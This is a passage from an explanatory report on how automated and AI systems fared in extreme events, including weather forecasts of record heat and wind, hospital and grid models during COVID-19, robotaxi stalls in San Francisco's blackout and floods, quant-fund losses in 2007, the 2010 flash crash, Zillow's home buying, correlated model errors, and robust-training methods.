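The disagreement about wind remains. HRES predicted the strength of 2020's record winds better than the AI models did, whichever data the researchers used. The newer ensembles have mixed results on land, and most AI forecasts still make hurricane winds too weak. None of these studies tested record rainfall, which causes many of the worst floods. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Tandon that the results were a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The newer results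 weaken that warning for heat, but it still makes sense for wind.

### The pandemic as an unplanned test

In early 2020, COVID-19 changed hospital admissions, shopping, travel and electricity use within weeks. Researchers could compare how automated systems behaved before and after, but this was only one shock, and usually no second system had faced the same conditions. The systems below are also old versions, so the figures don't describe current products.

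In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues studied an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm, made by the health-records company Epic, calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff if the score is high. When the pandemic reached the 24 hospitals, they cancelled planned operations and the number of patients fell by 35%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, so alerts per patient rose by a factor of 1.43/0.65, or 2.2.

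Part of that increase can be explained without a fault in the software. The patients who stayed away were probably healthier than those who came. If none of them would have set off an alert, their absence alone would raise alerts per patient by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. But it couldn't raise the total number of alerts, so the remaining factor of 1.43 must have come from new patients or from changes in how staff treated and recorded patients.

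Some of those extra alerts may have been correct. Severe COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does, and can itself lead to sepsis. The study didn't measure how many alerts were correct, so it can't show whether the model had stopped working or was responding to sicker patients. It does show that staff had many more alerts to deal with when they were already under strain. At the University of Michigan's hospital, doctors judged the alerts spurious and switched the model off in April 2020, leaving staff to rely on their own judgement.

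Researchers could have used similar hospitals that the virus hadn't yet reached as a control group, or checked a random sample of alerts against patients' final diagnoses in both periods. Without either, the comparison mixes the effect of the virus with the effects of the cancelled operations and every other change that spring.

Epic's sepsis model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Another study led by Wong tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. An ordinary test on local patients would have been enough to expose these problems. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. This should help with differences between hospitals, but hospitals can't train the model on patients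 with a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

Grid operators forecast electricity demand from the weather, the calendar and past use so that they can match supply to it. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, offices and factories closed and demand stopped following its usual patterns. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) used data from this period to compare conventional models with versions that kept adjusting to recent errors. The adjusting versions had much smaller errors on the same days.

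In a simplified example of such adjustment, demand drops 15% below the forecast overnight and stays there, and the model corrects 30% of its remaining error each day. The gap shrinks from 15% on the first day to 5.1% on the fourth and 1.2% on the eighth. On the first day, however, the model is as wrong as one that never adjusts, and the grid operator has to cover the whole difference with reserves.

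The French study tested both kinds of model on the same days, so it allows a comparison that the sepsis study doesn't. But the researchers already knew how the lockdown had turned out and could have chosen methods that suited it. A fairer trial would have used methods chosen before the lockdown. The study also covers only one country and one lockdown, so it can't show how often such methods would help in other shocks.

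The researchers reduced the first-day problem by using data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate the change in France. The same kind of transfer helped weather models with storms in another ocean. Italy's own forecasters had no earlier national lockdown in Europe to learn from.

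## Case reports: robotaxis in a blackout and in floods

The evidence on how robotaxis, or driverless taxis, cope with extreme events consists mostly of accounts of single incidents by companies, public agencies and journalists. No comparison exists like the French researchers' test of two forecasting methods on the same days of lockdown. Many of the accounts concern Waymo, which leads the American market and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

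### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. Sometimes the software first checks with remote staff that it is safe to go, and the car waits for their answer. According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

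The times below come from Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and from San Francisco's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own sites have lost power |
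| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, about 12 for every assistant. Waymo also had cars in other cities. When requests come in faster than staff can answer them, the wait keeps growing, as it did at the overloaded help desk.

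A robotaxi waiting for help does more harm than a waiting customer because it is stopped in the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, staff may have to free one particular car before any other can move, so answering requests in order of arrival can be wrong.

Suspending the service didn't clear Waymo's cars from the streets either, because the company let passengers finish their trips and the empty cars still had to park or return to their depots.

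### What the reported figures count

Waymo's January filing reported 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, a number the company had at first treated as confidential. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it counted stops as cars. The 829 cars stopped an average of about 1.9 times each.

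Many of the stops may have been unrelated to dark signals. Waymo says its total can include cars that stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or another vehicle in front. It also says only an expert review of each case could show whether the car needed help. Dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not give a failure rate.

In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others. SFMTA estimated up to 64 retrievals, since 4% of 1,593 is 63.7, and SFCTA gives the number as 63. This number doesn't show how many roads were blocked, because it includes cars that had parked out of the way and leaves out any car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

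The city's records are patchier but don't depend on Waymo. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Emergency calls of all kinds were only about 40% above average, so a general rise in calls doesn't explain the sevenfold increase. The agency thinks the true number was much higher, because staff were too busy to write everything down. Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. California has since ordered companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

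### A fallback that many cars need at once

A *fallback* is the person, simpler rule or safe stop that takes over when a system cannot or should not decide. When a Waymo car was unsure at a junction, its fallback was a person, and the car stood still in the road until that person answered. Most of the cars seem to have recognised the dark signals correctly, but hundreds of them relied on the same human help, and that help failed.

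As with the delivery robots that shared a mobile network, engineers could run any number of tests on one car at a time without finding this problem. In each test, the car would reach a dark signal, request confirmation, receive it within seconds and cross.

Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, hasn't reached an acceptable safe state on its own. He also points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars couldn't have reached the assistants, so more staff would not have helped.

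Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, according to a Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at the junctions where the software used to be unsure. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Neither change would obviously help if an earthquake caused a surge of requests about rubble or closed streets.

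On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China, with no outside disaster to explain it. Police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes some passengers being stranded for hours. Videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

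The cause was still under investigation the next day. A faulty update, a lost connection and a failed central computer would each need a different repair, so engineers elsewhere can learn little from the incident except that a whole fleet can stop at once. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences afterwards, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

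### Floods and the cost of caution

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek. A single car can make this kind of driving error no matter how many staff are available to help.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they all ran software with the same fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such floodwater. The temporary remedy, in place from the day of the accident, used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. It didn't fix the failure to stop, and Waymo was still developing the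 final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

These restrictions work only if someone predicts where the water will be. On 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta repeatedly drove through flooded streets with a journalist on board and then left her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also describes a video of a Waymo car stalled in water nearly up to its headlights. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

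In San Francisco that November, the problem was mostly that cars stopped. On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, nearly as much as in an average November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand and suspended service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 am, but the mayor said at least five cars got stuck. One blocked the lane with the least water. A passenger in another waited half an hour before staff moved the car aside remotely. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, and it is hard to tell from the outside which was true.

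SFist suggests that the fault behind the San Antonio accident came from over-correcting an earlier problem, in which Waymo cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. This is a guess supported by one video, but there is a real trade-off between stopping too often and driving into deep water. Suppose driving into deep water does 1,000 units of harm and stopping in the lane does 1. A car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1 in 1,000, which means stopping for a lot of puddles. In a city-wide storm, many cars stop at once, block each other and wait for the same assistants. If each stop then does 50 units of harm, a car should stop only when the chance exceeds 1 in 20. Engineers who set the rule by studying one car at a time would choose the first threshold and get far too many stops in the storm.

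Taking the cars off the road in advance avoids both errors. Waymo did this on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning, and again at 4 am on 23 November 2026, before the next storm. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, and the mayor was urging residents to avoid unnecessary travel. The pause probably caused passengers little inconvenience then. It would do much more harm in a city where many people relied on robotaxis to escape a flood.

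### The freeway ban

The day before the November storm, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced an order, dated 11 November and unrelated to weather, that barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering active construction zones. Three had entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and that the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

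Waymo had already tried to fix this fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six similar events in Phoenix in April and seven cars that drove between the cones into a Bay Area work zone on 18 May. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and returned to the freeways on 25 June, but the problem recurred less than five months later.

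Roadworks are neither rare nor extreme, so this was an ordinary driving error. The errors came in clusters because cars with the same software reached the same cones and made the same mistake, so the seven cars in May are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Part of the June remedy gave remote assistants a larger role when a car enters a construction zone, which adds work for the staff who couldn't keep up in the blackout.

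### The crash record

Waymo's record in ordinary traffic is very good. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a reduction of 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

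Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. The human rate comes from police records and mileage in the same areas. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this last correction, the 82% figure would fall to about 74%.

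The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body outside Waymo, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from all companies and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

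This is a good check, though it still relies on mileage from Waymo, the only company that provided any. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, and that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Insurance data also favour Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, its cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

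### Why miles say little about city-wide events

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car in traffic. It leaves out cases where a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, or where a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits someone else.

Even with a wider count, a larger problem would remain, because all the miles that the 829 cars drove during the blackout belong to one event. Ordinary crashes are mostly separate events, so each million miles adds new evidence about them. Suppose San Francisco had no other blackout of this size between August 2023, when California approved Waymo's commercial service there, and November 2026. With one event in 39 months, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from once in 130 years to 1.7 times a year. Driving ten times as many miles in those months would not have narrowed that range.

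A larger fleet increases the harm each event can do. If the number of cars doubles and the number of assistants stays the same, a blackout of the same size produces twice as many requests per assistant. This could happen even while the crash rate per mile keeps improving.

So far, the recorded benefit from fewer crashes is far greater than the recorded harm from the blackout and the floods. Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer crashes with injuries, while the known harms from the blackout are mainly delays. But the blackout was a fairly mild disaster. SFMTA is more worried about a major earthquake, in which gas leaks could start fires and stalled cars could block evacuation routes. Neither the crash record nor a single blackout is enough to estimate that risk.

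### What the cases leave open

Case reports don't show how often incidents happen, and even a complete list of incidents can mislead. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Choosing the right denominator for an incident rate is also difficult. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles and warns against comparing this rate with human crash rates. The incident count includes near misses and covers several places, but the mileage covers only California.

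There was also no control group for the blackout. Human taxi drivers must have caused some of the jams that evening, but city records weren't designed to separate their effect from Waymo's. A fair comparison would need the duration and location of every stop, data that Waymo has but the city doesn't.

It is also uncertain whether the repairs work. The freeway software appeared to be fixed in June but failed in November. The November storm didn't test the blackout repair, because the cars that got stuck had encountered water, not dark traffic signals. Testing that repair will take another large outage or a realistic drill. SFMTA has asked the regulator to require companies to take part in such drills, on the road if necessary, and to update their emergency plans as their fleets grow.

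## Case reports: trading and pricing systems in market shocks

Markets are an especially hard test for automated systems because prices, unlike a hurricane's path, move when people act on forecasts of them. Price changes are fat-tailed, as the figures for the S&P 500 and silver showed. One firm's sales lower the price for everyone else, which can force others to sell too. Crises also differ, so a system that survived one may not survive another.

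The three best-documented cases are older than today's language models and involved statistical models and simple automated rules. But like newer systems, each worked well in ordinary conditions and handled large sums with little human judgement on individual trades.

### The quant funds in August 2007

Quant funds pick their trades with statistical models. Many were *market-neutral*, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold borrowed shares of equal value that they expected to do badly. A general rise or fall in the market should then hardly affect the funds.

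In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suffered record losses. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date. Yet as the losses began, the S&P 500 rose 0.6% on Tuesday and 1.4% on Wednesday.

The funds kept their records secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on all American shares priced between $5 and $2,000. Each day the strategy gives share i, out of N shares, the weight

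wᵢ = −(1/N) × (return of share i yesterday − average return yesterday).

A positive weight means buying a stock and a negative one means selling it short, so the strategy buys yesterday's losers, shorts yesterday's winners and profits if those price moves reverse. Its average return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as competition grew. A fund could make up for this by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 the strategy needed leverage of about 8:1 to earn what it had earned in 1998 with 2:1. At 8:1, each dollar of capital supports $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales.

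In the simulation, the strategy lost money on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, then recovered most of it on Friday. The table shows simulated returns for the whole week, compounded daily, for funds that reacted differently to the losses.

| What the fund did on Thursday night | 2:1 leverage | 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all its positions | −0.7% | −5.5% |
| Sold half | −3.5% | −14.6% |
| Sold everything | −6.2% | −23.6% |

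By this estimate, the trading rule itself lost less than 1% over the week. Borrowing raised the loss to 5.5%, and selling at the bottom raised it to almost 24%. Selling was not always voluntary, because lenders can demand repayment when a fund's holdings lose value, and no one could count on a rebound on Thursday night. These are modelled losses for one simple strategy without trading costs, so they don't show how much each of these causes contributed to any real fund's losses.

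Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their shares in a hurry, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold as well. Many had similar holdings because their models had learned the same patterns from the same historical data. Many managers also used the same commercial software to measure risk.

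This could have happened even if the models' forecasts were right. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds that buy all shares with odd identification numbers and short all those with even ones. If one large fund has to close its positions quickly, the others lose money, even though the numbers have nothing to do with what the companies are worth.

Testing the same simulated strategy against the previous crisis would have given no warning, because it came through August 1998 almost unharmed, when Russia's default led to the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007 there were many more such funds, and they were larger. In one hedge-fund database, their average size grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007.

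In a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of the sales in records of individual trades. They ranked shares by five measures that quant funds commonly use, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, and calculated how much of the variation in trading volume across shares these rankings explained. The figure had never passed 5% before July 2007, but it exceeded 10% in early August, as one would expect if funds that relied on these measures were selling their holdings. They also found signs that *market makers*, traders who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, withdrew money from 8 August, which left fewer buyers for the shares funds were selling.

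This evidence fits Khandani and Lo's explanation well, but it is indirect. In 2007 they thought some insiders already knew what had happened. A year later they doubted that even the firms involved had seen everything that happened, and they still told readers to be sceptical of their hypotheses.

Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said at the time that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo reply that the assumed distribution must have been wrong, the same conclusion that Taleb drew from the "10 sigma" loss of 1998. They doubt that the strategies' basic logic broke down, but think the funds' risk models may have failed because they treated market risk as something the funds' own trades couldn't affect. They also doubt that firms would voluntarily borrow less, because any fund that broke an agreement to do so could earn higher returns and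 draw investors away from the others.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2007 losses built up over days, but on 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The main indices were already down over 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the report by the US stock market and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company used an algorithm that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Such a rule is meant to work because one can sell more in a busy market without moving the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues,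 quotes at length the official account of how this went wrong.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that volume allowed about 2,400 further sales, roughly twelve times what these traders had just absorbed, so volume was no longer a good measure of how much the market could take.

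By 2:45 pm the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-mini price stabilised and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

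Kirilenko and colleagues compared the trading on that day with the three days before, using records that identified every account. The high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell, while the slower market makers did. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net on any of the four days, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Trading as usual was therefore not enough to absorb the much heavier selling that day. An earlier version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by competing with other traders for immediate execution.

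Years later, the authorities identified another contributor, Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called *spoofing*, to make other traders expect prices to fall. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 pm New York time. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance. However, the court found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 11 other days, none of which is known for a comparable crash, so spoofing alone is a poor explanation.

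The algorithm followed its instructions, so the clearest error was the company's decision to let it sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit on a day when the market was already falling. Borrowing played no obvious part in that decision. Nobody can know how far the market would have fallen with a slower sale or without Sarao.

### Zillow's home buying

Zillow, an American property website, is known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners and resold them a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff.

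Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the whole operation lost over $380 million in the third quarter, including the write-down.

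The newspaper also reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. Zillow still held between 6,648 and 9,680 of the homes it had just bought, depending on how many of its sales that quarter were of those homes. The write-down works out to $31,000 to $46,000 per home, about 8–11% of the average offering price.

An 8% error on one home is not unusual, but these errors were a problem because they had the same sign. Suppose a company buys 9,680 homes at $400,000 each, and its estimates are independently off by 10% in either direction. The errors nearly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $4 million. If every estimate is instead 8% too high, the company loses $310 million.

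Zillow could lose money on a home even if house prices rose. Suppose a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for six months, but they rise by only 0.5% a month. The home then sells for about 6% less than expected, which can easily exceed the profit margin. Zillow said forecasting prices six months or more ahead had proved too hard, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. A shortage of workers also delayed resales, so each forecast had to hold for longer.

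A company that uses a model to price its offers for homes can overpay on average even if the model's estimates are right on average. Owners know things about their homes that aren't in the model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the company buys more of the homes it has overvalued.

The forecasts largely determined the loss per home, and Zillow's management decided how many homes to buy. With the same error per home, buying 2,000 homes that quarter instead of 9,680 would have meant a write-down of about $63 million. Zillow could also have offered less and accepted that fewer owners would sell. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the closure to the unpredictability of prices and said that growing the business further would make earnings too volatile. The published figures don't separate the model's estimates from any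 adjustments managers made to them, so they don't show how far the model was to blame. Zillow could afford the loss, since it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of the quarter.

### Can a system learn from rare crises?

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), the economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors Macrae and Uthemann doubt that AI can learn enough from past crises to cope with new ones. They accept that AI will help with routine risk management, where data are plentiful and the rules are fairly stable. But crises that threaten the whole financial system are rare, and each differs in its details, so the next one is likely to start somewhere that nobody was watching. People also adapt to whatever system is in charge and look for ways around it, which makes the old data less relevant.

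A trading firm may record millions of prices a day, but if a country has one financial crisis every 40 years, a century of records contains only two or three. The mass sale by quant funds in August 2007 supports this point. More data from earlier years would have added very little, because those years contained no such sale, and the closest thing to a crisis, in 1998, made the funds' strategy look safe.

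In April 2025, the S&P 500 fell by about 10.5% over two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, then rose by 9.5% in a single day when he suspended most of them. A fund that sold after the fall and missed the rebound would have repeated the mistake of 2007. But both moves followed Trump's decisions, which are hard to predict from past prices.

The argument is weaker against systems that look for fragility instead of trying to predict the crisis. The simulated strategy's profits had been shrinking for a decade, and the borrowing needed to make up for it had roughly quadrupled since 1998. Both trends were visible in ordinary data, without any example of a crash. A fund couldn't have used them to predict when the trouble would start, but they were a good reason to borrow less. The weather experiments also suggest that a model can sometimes learn from similar events elsewhere, though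 storms in different oceans are probably more alike than crises in different markets.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could either steady the financial system or destabilise it, depending on how severe the shock is, what goals the AI's owners have given it and how other participants respond. Fast systems that buy when prices dip may end a small shock sooner. But if the shock is large enough that each firm's best move is to get out before the others, the same speed makes the crisis faster and more intense.

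### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If many firms use AI to trade, the danger depends heavily on how similar their errors are. Suppose N firms each make a forecast whose error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If 100 firms make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average error is a tenth of a single firm's, but it is more than half if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging across 100 such firms then reduces error only about as much as averaging across three independent ones, and adding more firms barely helps.

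Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this kind of similarity across more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

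Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since a good multiple-choice test includes plausible wrong answers, and people choose the same ones. The result still counts against the assumption that buying from different suppliers makes firms' errors independent. It is weaker evidence about markets, because answering test questions is very different from trading.

Firms can also get into trouble together without making similar errors. In Khandani and Lo's example of odd and even numbers, holding the same shares was enough. In the flash crash, firms with quite different programs together made the fall worse. A regulator assessing how exposed a market is would therefore need to know what firms hold, how much they have borrowed and what would make them sell, as well as which models they use.

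The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the world's financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms' reliance on a few suppliers and on similar models and data could make markets move together more strongly under stress. It also noted that authorities lack good data on how firms use AI. The Board based its warning on reasoning about what could happen and did not measure how much herding AI has caused.

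*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested several published trading strategies that use language models on two decades of past data and more than 100 shares. The advantages that earlier studies had reported over shorter periods and fewer shares mostly shrank. The strategies tended to be too cautious when the market was rising and to take too much risk when it was falling, which led to heavy losses.

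Such tests may even overstate how well the models perform. If a language model's training text extends past a crash, it probably includes accounts of that crash, and the model may recognise the period from the news it receives as input. A live test avoids this problem but may run for years without a crisis. Neither kind of test shows what happens when thousands of similar systems trade with each other, because both assume that the model's own trades have little or no effect on prices.

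## Trials of technical protections

Engineers can guard against failures like these by training a system to do well in bad cases, creating artificial examples of extremes missing from its data, combining it with physical laws or fixed rules, or detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback.

### Training for bad cases

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(caseᵢ, θ), which gives every past case the same weight. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) instead solves

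min over θ of [ max over Q in B of the average loss under Q ].

Here B is the *ambiguity set*, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines as a family of probability distributions consistent with what the engineers know. For each candidate setting θ, training looks for the distribution in B under which θ performs worst. It then picks the θ with the best worst-case performance.

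*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from work by Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/q) × average of max(X − η, 0) },

where X is the loss and the best η is the level at which the worst cases begin. Minimising CVaR is also a form of DRO, in which B contains every reweighting that makes no case more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 5%, a bad case can count up to 20 times.

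Suppose a firm compares two policies over 100 equally likely scenarios.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 99 scenarios | 1 | 2.5 |
| Cost in the bad scenario | 101 | 2.5 |
| Average cost | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Both averages if the bad scenario is missing from the data | 1 | 2.5 |

Policy A's five worst scenarios cost 101, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 21. Minimising CVaR therefore selects B, whereas minimising the mean selects A. The 5% cutoff hardly matters, since A's worst half averages 3, still more than B's. But if the data omit the 101-cost scenario, A appears to cost less on both measures and both methods select it.

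*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as whether a credit-card customer will default. TabPFN predicts the label of each new row by comparing that row with labelled ones. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of the training rows, its accuracy averaged about 66% across four groups but was about 31% on the worst one.

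The researchers sorted the training rows into clusters without using the true group labels. They then adjusted 8,320 of the model's parameters, 0.016% of the total, to lower the loss under the worst mixture of clusters. The adjustment changes how much weight each labelled row has in a prediction. Across five data sets, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy across groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%. That average counts small groups as much as large ones, so accuracy over all customers could still have fallen.

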